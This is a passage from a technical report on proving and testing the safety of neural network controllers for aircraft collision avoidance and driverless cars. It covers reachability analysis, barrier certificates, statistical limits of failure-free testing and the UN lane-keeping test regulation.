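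The calculated sets are usually too large, and the excess can grow from round to round. Imagine a robot that drives towards a wall and chooses a new speed every second. Its distance from the wall is p metres, and its controller always sets the speed to v = p/2 metres per second. The distance one second later is

p′ = p − v

so the distance halves every second and the robot never hits the wall. Suppose it starts between 8 and 10 metres away. A tool that keeps only the ranges of p and v gets the following results.

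| Time | True distance (m) | Calculated distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 |
| 1 s | 4 to 5 | 3 to 6 |
| 2 s | 2 to 2.5 | 0 to 4.5 |
| 3 s | 1 to 1.25 | −2.25 to 4.5 |

After three seconds the calculated set includes a crash, because the tool has combined the shortest distance with the highest speed, although this controller drives slowly at short distances. Every second, the true range shrinks by half while the calculated range grows by half.

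A tool can avoid this by keeping the formula for the speed, since p − p/2 is p/2. A real network and a curved flight path have no such simple formula, so many tools approximate them with polynomials and bound the error. Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, do this for spacecraft guidance and split the starting region wherever a polynomial is too inaccurate. Splitting reduces the error, but halving the range of each of twelve variables produces 4,096 pieces. The calculation can be exact if the plant is linear and the network consists of ReLU units, as *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) shows for sets traced backwards.

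*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) shows how much the excess matters in a toy problem, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the network gets the car out despite disturbances of up to a quarter of the engine's full force. In simulations with the worst disturbances, the car still got out when the disturbances were almost half the engine's full force. Part of this gap comes from over-approximation.

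### VerticalCAS and its pilot

The same paper contains a proof for an early version of VerticalCAS, again with an intruder in level flight. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the states into 3.65 million cells and used Reluplex to find every advisory the networks could give in each cell. This took 32.8 million queries and 175 hours of processor time. They then tracked the reachable cells over the 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. None of the final cells lay within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude, so no near midair collision can occur in the model.

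The guarantee depends on how hard the pilot accelerates. For most advisories, the model assumes an acceleration between a quarter and a third of g. If the model allows up to half of g, the reachable set overlaps the collision zone and the proof fails.

The guarantee also fails if the pilot takes three seconds to respond. If the aircraft is slightly below the intruder, the system may advise a descent while the pilot continues to climb for a few seconds. The aircraft may then be above the intruder, so the system advises a climb just as the pilot begins to descend. This can repeat until the aircraft meet. The attempted proof exposed this weakness in the design, and Julian and Kochenderfer found that a rule against reversing the advice more than once restores the guarantee.

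### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of tools for closed-loop proofs. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's results for neural network controllers, with four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and 12 benchmarks. The controllers are tiny compared with the networks in VNN-COMP. Each has at most a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, and the inputs are measurements such as positions and speeds, not images. The cruise controller has five layers of 20 units, and the docking controller has two layers of 256. The proofs cover between 0.4 and 40 seconds of operation.

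CORA was the only tool with a result for every benchmark. It proved 14 of its 23 instances, found violations in seven and left two undecided. Some of its results are below.

| Task | Time covered | CORA's result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 5 s | Proved | 3.2 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set altitude | 5 s | Proved | 33 s |
| Steer round an obstacle, standard training | 6 s | Proved | 411.6 s |
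| Steer round an obstacle, robust training | 6 s | Proved | 2.3 s |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 10 s | Proved for a smaller starting set | 227 s |
| Keep an airplane close to its course | 2 s | Violation found | 6.8 s |
| Keep to a speed limit while docking a spacecraft | 40 s | Undecided | 95 s |

The two obstacle controllers have the same size and task, but the developers trained the standard one on individual states and the other on whole sets of uncertain states. The second was about 180 times faster to verify, and JuliaReach could not verify the standard controller at all. Designers who want a proof therefore have good reason to plan for it before training.

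For the pole on a cart, CORA had to shrink the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original width, leaving only 2.6% of the original volume. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds require 500 rounds of calculation, and each round can add to the excess.

The docking benchmark has a speed limit that rises with the distance from the other spacecraft. Simulated runs look stable, but CORA's reachable set grows uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set also leaves very little margin, because in its worst corner the spacecraft is already within 2% of the limit. JuliaReach found a proof only after the range of starting speeds was halved.

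The airplane controller violates its specification. CORA found a run that leaves the permitted region and confirmed it with guaranteed bounds. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach also found violations. The airplane model is simplified, with mass and gravity both set to 1, so these results are weak evidence about any real aircraft.

Results also vary widely between tools. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting ranges were a hundred times narrower in six dimensions, which reduced the starting set to a trillionth of its original volume. The organisers reused the 2025 benchmarks, and the tools proved or refuted essentially the same instances as the year before, although JuliaReach became much faster on several.

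### Ten seconds of VerticalCAS

One of the competition's benchmarks uses VerticalCAS with nine small networks, each with five layers of 20 units. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and descending, 25 seconds before the two lose horizontal separation. It must be more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at the end of each of the next ten seconds.

The full benchmark lets the pilot choose among several accelerations every second. Because the tools cannot handle all the combinations efficiently, the organisers allow two simpler pilots. One always chooses the middle acceleration, and the other always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach got the same results for both pilots.

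| Initial descent rate | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |

The ten seconds end 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, so these violations are not collisions. The networks did not cause all of them. For example, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second is only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds, even if the pilot immediately pulls up at a third of gravity, the strongest response in the model. No advisory could have met the specification in this case, and the same is true at 28.5 feet per second. At 22.5 feet per second, the result depends on how hard the pilot pulls up.

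### Barrier certificates

Reachability tools normally cover a limited time. A barrier certificate can cover unlimited time without following the system from step to step. It is a function B that gives each state a number and, for some threshold β, meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ β for every starting state x
- B(x) > β for every unsafe state x
- if B(x) ≤ β, then B(x′) ≤ β for the next state x′

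The third condition makes the set of states with B(x) ≤ β invariant, which means that a system inside the set stays inside it. The system starts in this set and all unsafe states lie outside it, so it can never reach one.

For the robot, B(p) = −p with β = 0 is enough. B is negative at the starting distances of 8 to 10 metres and positive at any position beyond the wall. If p is at least 0, then so is p/2, the distance one second later. This proves that the robot never goes beyond the wall, whereas the range calculation failed after three seconds.

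Finding such a function is the hard part. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues train a second network alongside the controller to serve as the certificate. The certificate's value must fall by at least a fixed amount at every step until the spacecraft reaches its goal. The value cannot fall forever, so this also proves that the spacecraft arrives. A network verifier checks the conditions, and any counterexamples it finds go into the training data. Each check involves only one step of the closed loop, so errors do not build up over time.

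On a spacecraft docking task, this method produced a controller with proofs that the spacecraft would arrive and keep to a safe speed. The reachability methods that Mandal and colleagues tried on the task all failed. One divided the states into cells and kept finding paths between cells that led away from the goal, although no real spacecraft would follow them. But Mandal and colleagues had made the task easier than the ARCH-COMP version by training the controller from starting points within 5 metres instead of 150 and cutting its layers from 256 units to 20.

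### From a safe envelope to a network property

A cruise control has to be safe however long the trip lasts. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer introduced VerSAILLE, a method that proves safety over unlimited time by reasoning first about the machine being controlled and then about the neural network.

Engineers begin with a control envelope, a rule for which actions are acceptable in each state. For the robot, the envelope could allow any speed between 0 and p, because at such a speed the robot cannot pass the wall before its next decision. They then prove that every controller that keeps to the envelope is safe forever, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X and differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with continuous motion. The proof includes an invariant, which for the robot is p ≥ 0.

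VerSAILLE combines the invariant and the envelope into a property of the network f:

p ≥ 0 ⟹ 0 ≤ f(p) ≤ p

The controller f(p) = p/2 meets this condition. The verifier again examines a single run of the network, but the property it checks now comes from a proof about the plant. If the property holds, every decision the network makes is acceptable, and the envelope's guarantee also applies to the network.

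Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but real envelopes often have curved boundaries, partly because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) replaced the curves with straight lines. Teuber and colleagues also use linear approximations, but check each suspected counterexample against the exact curve. One of their proofs would have failed without this check.

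They applied the method to eight VerticalCAS networks with six layers of 45 units each, one for each previous advisory except "clear of conflict". For intruders in level flight, they proved the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six are unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of counterexamples. In one case, the pilot is already climbing on the system's advice when the network's advisory changes to a descent, and a near midair collision follows six seconds later. Having two safe networks does not make the whole system safe, because a change of advisory can bring one of the other six into use. The two safe networks also have counterexamples when the intruder climbs or descends.

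This result is compatible with Julian and Kochenderfer's proof because the networks and starting states differ. Julian and Kochenderfer began 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, with no advisory in force. VerSAILLE checks every state in the invariant, including states that the system's own earlier advice might never lead to, so its result is stricter and does not depend on how the aircraft reached a dangerous state.

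### Small errors in a safe envelope

An envelope can be proved safe and still fail with the slightest error. If the robot stands right at the wall, the only acceptable speed is exactly zero, and any error in the motor causes a crash. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, found the same weakness in the earlier cruise control envelope. It let the car come so close that only full braking would prevent a crash, and the proof assumed that the brakes deliver exactly that force.

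They treat the problem as a game in which the controller chooses an action and an opponent then adds the most harmful error within a fixed limit. An envelope is robust if the controller always has an action that stays safe whatever the opponent does. The robot's envelope becomes robust if the robot may also drive backwards. Teuber and colleagues revised the cruise control envelope and proved that the network respects it despite such errors. The proof took nine minutes instead of two. The two safe VerticalCAS networks also passed for a small error limit. Another tool then generated fixed-point code with rounding errors below that limit, so the proof for these networks covers the code as well as exact arithmetic.

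### What the model leaves out

A closed-loop proof covers only the plant as modeled and the property as stated. The original VerSAILLE example guarantees for unlimited time that a car will not hit the one in front, but its model keeps the front car at a constant speed, so the guarantee does not cover a front car that brakes.

Even a minor modelling choice can reverse the result. In ARCH-COMP, three tools proved that a neural network controller brings a pendulum into the required position in time, assuming that the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. Another tool, immrax, can handle only controllers that act continuously, and it found that the same network fails under that assumption. Both results are correct under their own assumptions, but a given machine can match only one of them.

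Engineers can measure many of these things, for example by timing pilots and testing brakes, and then choose limits for the model that leave a margin. Wider limits make the reachable sets larger and a proof less likely to succeed.

Writing the property is often difficult too. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues describe how a requirement passes from safety engineers to control engineers and then to specialists in formal logic, and how these groups often misunderstand one another. The paper's example requirement, that a temperature must never go above 60 °C, is easy to formalise because temperature is already a number in the model.

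A car has to avoid pedestrians, but no model represents "pedestrian" as a number. As with stop signs, nobody can write a formula that identifies every image of a pedestrian. The formula would have to include a child half hidden by a parked van and a person in a wheelchair in heavy rain, but exclude a life-size figure on a poster. Such a formula would already be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary.

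I find no way round this argument for a complete proof from pixels to brakes.

### Proofs that allow for wrong perception

Engineers can still prove part of the system safe if they assume a limit on the error in perception. Suppose the robot's sensor may be wrong by up to 0.25 metres. If the robot subtracts 0.25 metres from the measured distance m and sets its speed to half the result, (m − 0.25)/2, its speed is never more than half the true distance, p/2, and it cannot hit the wall. When the measurement is below 0.25 metres, this speed is negative, so the robot must be able to back away. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert prove a similar result for their own robot, with errors in both measured distance and speed. But a limit on the error is a strong assumption for a camera, because the network may miss a pedestrian altogether, and no margin in the braking distance makes up for that.

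A perception contract is a more flexible form of this assumption. It states how accurate perception must be under given conditions, for example that in daylight the system reports every unobstructed pedestrian within 50 metres and locates them to within a metre. The contract can allow larger position errors for distant people, whose exact position matters less. Engineers prove that the car is safe whenever the contract holds, then check separately whether the camera network meets it.

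This makes the specification problem smaller. The contract refers to people on the road, and a human who labels test images can recognise them without a formula. But the labels cover only a sample of images, so developers cannot use them to prove that the contract holds for every image. Developers could instead prove it for every image that a simulator can produce from a range of positions and lighting conditions, but they would have to assume that the simulator's images are enough like the real camera's.

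Other methods calculate a probability instead of establishing certainty. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) does this for networks based on VerticalCAS. It combines proved limits on the networks' advice with a model of how likely different aircraft movements are, so the result is only as accurate as that model.

Conformal prediction needs no such model. Developers run the system n times and record the largest error in each run, such as the greatest distance from the planned path. If the next run comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones, so that any order of the n + 1 runs is equally likely, then

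P(next error ≤ largest earlier error) ≥ n/(n + 1)

*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to obtain a statistical guarantee for a network that steers a simple model car along a planned path. After 99 runs, for example, there is at least a 99% probability that the error in the next run will be no larger than the largest so far. If an error of that size is safe, the next run will be safe with at least the same probability.

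The formula works for any network, including one that reads camera images, and it doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. However, the errors must be measurable, and the guarantee no longer applies if the weather, the traffic or the camera changes. Successive images from one drive are also too similar to count as separate runs. To guarantee a failure probability of one in a billion per run, the formula requires 999,999,999 earlier runs.

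## What failure-free testing can show statistically

Conformal prediction requires almost a billion runs to support a failure probability of one in a billion. Ordinary statistical analysis of test results has the same limitation, and a short calculation gives the required length of a failure-free test.

### The 3/r rule

Suppose a system fails at an average rate of r per hour, and a failure is equally likely at any moment, whatever happened before. Divide a test of t hours into n short intervals. The chance of a failure in each is about rt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

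P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−rt)

The tester wants a test that a system with rate r would pass only 5% of the time. That requires e^(−rt) = 0.05, so rt is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, and

t ≈ 3/r

For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50% it becomes 0.7. "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of r or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean a 95% probability that this system's rate is below r. That probability also depends on how likely the system was to be good before the test.

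Butler and Finelli (1991) explain in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that the formula also applies to the systematic errors of a fixed controller, because the inputs arrive unpredictably. If the program receives K inputs an hour and each has probability p of causing a failure, the failure rate is Kp.

For aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the rule requires 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years.

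Cars have a less demanding benchmark. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the 2013 death rate on US roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries and crashes are more frequent than deaths, so the same comparison with human drivers would take less driving, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

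### The effect of a failure

If one failure occurs in a test of length t, the tester needs the probability that a system with failure rate r would have at most one. That probability is e^(−rt)(1 + rt), which falls to 5% when rt is 4.74. The same reasoning applies to more failures.

| Failures during the test | Multiple of 1/r | Hours to show one per billion hours | Miles to show 1.09 per 100 million miles |
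|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.0 billion | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4.7 billion | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 6.3 billion | 578 million |
| 5 | 10.5 | 10.5 billion | 964 million |
| 10 | 17.0 | 17.0 billion | 1.56 billion |

The tester has to choose the row in advance. If a company plans to test for 275 million miles but extends the test to 435 million after a death, an unsafe car gets two chances to pass. A car with exactly the human fatality rate would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

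Safe cars can also fail the test. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and even one ten times as safe as human drivers has only a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if a car's death rate is 20% below the human one, a test must cover 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the car is safer than human drivers by any amount. Their hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive that far.

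### The case against testing for extreme reliability

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, concluded that nobody can establish the reliability of life-critical software by experiment. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at the same time would take an average of 114 years to produce one.

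Repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not bring the required testing down to a practical length. The longer journal version, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, tests this approach on data from an experiment with six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability below 3 in 10¹⁵. If the trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Voting among several versions does not avoid the problem, because the rate at which they fail together would also have to be too low to measure.

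Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by a different route. They asked how far a test should change the beliefs of someone who already has an opinion about the system. In their model, two numbers, a and b, describe that opinion, roughly as if the person had already seen a failures in b hours. After t₀ further hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

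((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

For someone who starts with no relevant knowledge, the probability that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, that person should expect an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of another million. They would need to see a billion failure-free hours before expecting an even chance of another billion.

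A strong prior opinion would help, but it also needs evidence. Suppose a company's development method has produced an adequate system in all of its n previous projects. If nothing else is known about the method's success rate, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next system will also be adequate at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next system will be inadequate.

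Neither paper implies that such software is unsafe. It may be extremely reliable, but its makers cannot know that until it has been used a great deal. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) emphasised in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that there is no universal limit on what testing can show, in response to writers who had attributed such a limit to them. Testing works well for modest targets. For example, showing that a failure with major but not fatal consequences occurs less than once in 100,000 hours would require running a hundred units for 125 days without such a failure.

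### Two assumptions

These calculations assume that the test conditions match those of service, because the failure rate r depends on both the controller and its environment. If a car's vision network fails on wet roads at dusk, the same network will have a higher failure rate in Seattle than in Phoenix. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another. Engineers call the mix of situations met in service the operational profile, and the tests have to match it.

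They also assume that the software stays fixed. Every hour in the total has to come from the same controller.

Both assumptions usually fail in practice, but Strigini (2025), in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends the calculation as a best case. If a company's mileage would not support its claim even with an unchanging car on unchanging roads, it will not support it under less favourable conditions. An exception is a test that is harder than normal operation in a known way, because each mile can then provide more evidence.

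The exponential formula also assumes that miles are independent of each other. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor doubts this. As failure-free miles accumulate, confidence in the claim can rise and then fall, plausibly because a very long run of successes is also consistent with each success making the next more likely. A few scattered failures are evidence against such dependence, so after them, confidence can approach certainty with enough further driving.

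Derek Jones, another participant in the mailing-list discussion, called Kalra and Paddock's estimate of centuries of driving "just silly" because it assumed only a hundred cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but operating a fleet of that size would already amount to general use. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass operation before it begins.

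### Adding confidence from before the test

The 3/r rule does not account for what engineers already knew about the controller, such as proofs about its network or the record of similar designs. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge, but normally requires a probability distribution over possible failure rates. Few assessors could justify a specific distribution, and when testing produces no failures, the details of that distribution largely determine the estimated failure rate.

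Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the version by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states only a probability θ that the car's failure rate is no higher than an ambitious goal ε. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. If the claim is a failure rate below p, with p higher than ε, the worst case puts the good possibility exactly at ε and the bad one just above p, where it is hardest to detect. After n failure-free miles, the confidence in the claim is at least

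θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If ε is zero, θ is the probability that the system is perfect. Rushby uses this probability to explain why aviation's development rules might work.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's benchmark. In their calculation, a company that is 90% confident before any road test that its car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If its prior confidence is 10%, it needs 476 million miles.

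The saving comes almost entirely from the prior. With a 90% prior, the odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1 and only have to rise to 19 to 1. With a 50% prior, the formula gives 273 million miles, about the same as the 3/r rule, and with a 95% prior it requires no driving.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90% on the car's simpler safety systems, such as one that brings it to a stop, which may contain no learned parts and so allow conventional verification. They would support the figure with the record of similar systems. But by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a record must show eight successes out of eight to justify 90%. If success means a car type a hundred times safer than human drivers, demonstrating one success by driving would take 27 billion miles without a death. No such record exists, so for now the 90% would rest mainly on engineering judgement.

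A single death also eliminates most of the reduction in required miles. With the same 90% prior, the requirement under Zhao and colleagues' general formula rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. They assume that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles. After a death, the worst case assigns the whole 90% to that rate, and even one death is strong evidence against a rate so low. For aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, the method helps little even without failures. Even with 90% confidence at the start that the software is perfect, reaching 95% confidence that it meets the limit takes about 750 million failure-free hours, or 85,000 years.

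The quality of the records also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a car's monitor that either accepts a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. A log may show four errors in 50,000 decisions without recording whether the monitor intervened unnecessarily or missed a danger. The paper finds that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

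### Faster and selective simulation

Faster testing is now practical for small networks. Butler and Finelli doubted that it would help, because a flight controller already keeps its computer busy and checking each answer takes extra time, but a computer that simulates a million seconds of flight every second would get through 3 billion hours in 125 days. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that confidence then depends on the test equipment and on the program that judges the results.

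VerticalCAS's safety proof failed when the pilot took three seconds to respond. If every pilot in a simulator responds immediately, billions of hours of simulation will provide no evidence about slow ones. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) find in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that there is still no rigorous way to measure how faithful a driving simulator is and convert the result into a safety risk.

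Simulators can also save time by skipping uneventful driving. Importance sampling does this while still estimating the natural failure rate. The tester draws dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If situation x has probability P(x) on the road and Q(x) in the simulator, the estimate from n runs is

(1/n) × Σ fail(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

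where fail(x) is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it does not.

If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in a million miles, and the car hits one in a hundred such pedestrians, it will have one collision per 100 million miles. A simulator that stages this event in every run would produce about 100 collisions in 10,000 runs. Multiplying the resulting 1% collision rate by one in a million gives the collision rate per mile on the road to within about 20%. Ordinary driving would need 10 billion miles for the same precision.

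This method reduces the amount of testing needed, but the accuracy of its estimate depends on the figure of one in a million. If pedestrians step out ten times as often, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate. The method also misses any failure in a situation that the simulator never produces. Testers therefore need a good idea of where the controller is weak, which can be hard to judge because a network may fail in scenes that look easy to people.

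### Near-misses and disengagements

Testers can also save time by counting something more frequent than deaths. If near-misses happen a thousand times as often as fatal crashes, testers can measure the near-miss rate with about a thousandth of the driving. To get the death rate, they multiply the near-miss rate by the ratio of deaths to near-misses.

For human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's figures imply one death for every 174 reported crashes. A driverless car may have a different ratio. If it crashes half as often as people do, but each crash is three times as likely to kill, its death rate is 50% higher. Measuring that ratio means counting deaths, which again requires the hundreds of millions of miles of driving that the proxy was meant to avoid. Near-misses are still useful to developers, who can investigate each one and fix its cause.

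Disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the system, are a weaker proxy because they also depend on how cautious the human is. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted growth models to disengagements from 51 months of road tests by Waymo, the American driverless-car company. The group's 2020 paper recommends using forecasts from such models to plan tests, but argues against basing safety decisions on them.

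### Software updates

Strictly, every update resets the count of failure-free miles to zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test evidence supports a reliability claim only for the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can make things worse, because it may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit on how much harm that fault could do.

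Koopman (2025) suggests in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that updates may come weekly. In a week, Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would drive 420,000 miles. A week without a death would show, with 95% confidence, only that the death rate is below about 650 times the human rate. To collect 275 million miles before the next update, a company would need about 65,000 cars driving day and night.

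Discarding all earlier evidence seems too strict if an update only corrects a street name on the map. With conventional software, engineers can sometimes argue that a change affects one isolated part. But retraining a network may change every weight, and so may change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the update.

Zhao and colleagues' method can carry over some of the evidence from the old version to the new one. The assessor states a probability φ that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the company wants to make the same claim for the new one.

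| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more driving than the old one did, because the company's 90% confidence in its ambitious goal applied only to the old version. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city, where φ is the confidence that the new roads are no more dangerous.

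Even 99% is demanding for a retrained network. Developers can rerun their old tests on it, but those tests are a limited sample and would probably miss a new fault that causes one death per 50 million miles.

A company can also limit how much it claims at each stage. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which a fleet grows in steps and each step needs only a conservative estimate of the chance of getting through the next period without a failure. Such claims are much easier to support. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer without prior knowledge, a fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death has a 91% chance of driving another 10 million without one, if the software and the roads stay the same.

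## Test batteries built from scenarios

Developers can describe a dangerous situation as a scenario, such as a slower car pulling into the lane from the right, and stage it on a track or in a simulator. A test battery is a set of scenarios with a criterion for passing each one. Because people choose the scenarios, the share that a car fails is not its failure rate in traffic. A battery can still expose faults that ordinary driving would take years to reveal.

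### What the controller has to conform to

In conformance testing, engineers give a reference model and its implementation the same starting conditions and the same inputs, and compare the outputs. For a controller that picks one of nine advisories, they can require identical outputs. A moving machine never matches its model exactly, so Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, allow small differences in both time and value. Let y(t) be the model's output at time t and y′(s) the implementation's output at time s. The two runs conform if for every t there is an s with

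|t − s| < τ and ‖y(t) − y′(s)‖ < ε

and if the same holds with the two outputs exchanged. The systems conform if this is true for every starting condition and every input, over a stated test duration. For machines that switch between modes, such as gears, the matched outputs must also come after the same number of switches.

The tolerance in time is necessary because signals can change suddenly. If the model applies the brakes at 1.00 seconds and the real car at 1.05 seconds, the two differ by the whole braking force at 1.02 seconds, although they behave almost identically. But the tolerance also means that two signals can count as close when they vibrate in opposite directions over times shorter than τ. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) mentions a stricter version based on the Skorokhod metric, which matches the two runs by stretching time without changing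 the order of events.

If the model predicts a range of behaviour instead of a single run, engineers need a different definition of conformance. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) sets out several. Reachset conformance requires every measurement to lie inside the model's reachable set at that moment. Trace conformance requires one run of the model to match the whole series of measurements. For example, a model might assume that a car brakes at a constant rate of between 5 and 7 metres per second squared. A real car that brakes at 5 for a second and then at 7 stays inside the predicted range of positions throughout, but no single run of the model reproduces its path.

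Abbas and colleagues argue that testing an implementation against its specification is not enough, because much of a complex machine's behaviour is never specified. An implementation that stays close to a trusted model also shares the model's good behaviour in matters that nobody wrote down.

Developers of learned controllers usually lack this benefit because they have no trusted model. VerticalCAS is an exception because its table serves as one. Testers of a car that drives by camera have to use explicit requirements instead. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose checking whether the whole system meets its requirements and safety properties. Whatever the requirements leave out goes untested. Regulators can partly fill this gap by comparing the car with a model of a careful human driver.

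### The UN tests for automated lane keeping

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) uses both requirements and driver models. It covers systems that drive a car within its lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The driver must take over when prompted. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

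A government authority, or a technical service acting for it, carries out or witnesses at least the following track tests. Systems that can change lanes undergo additional tests.

| Test | What it must include | How the car passes |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | A lead vehicle that swerves; another vehicle close alongside; at least five minutes for systems limited to 60 km/h | Stays in its lane |
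| Blocked lane | A stationary car, motorcycle and pedestrian; several obstacles in a row; a curve | Does not collide, up to its top speed |
| Crossing pedestrian | A dummy that crosses at 5 km/h | Does not collide, at speeds up to 60 km/h |
| Braking lead vehicle | Braking at 6 m/s² or more to a standstill | Does not collide |
| Cut-in | Various gaps, speeds and sideways speeds | Does not collide if the formula below applies |
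| Cut-out | A lead vehicle that swerves and reveals a stationary obstacle | Does not collide |
| Sensor range | Motorcycles and pedestrians at the edges of the sensors' view | Detects them at the declared distances |
| Harmless object | A manhole cover or small branch, for example | Does not brake harder than 5 m/s² |

The cut-in test has the most precise criterion. Time to collision (TTC) is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing, v. The tester measures it when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The car must avoid a collision if

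TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

provided that the other vehicle keeps a steady, lower speed and that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The first term is the time to collision needed to brake at 6 m/s² until the speeds match. The second leaves 0.35 seconds before full braking. If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the car has to cope with any TTC above 1.18 seconds, which is a gap of 11.8 metres.

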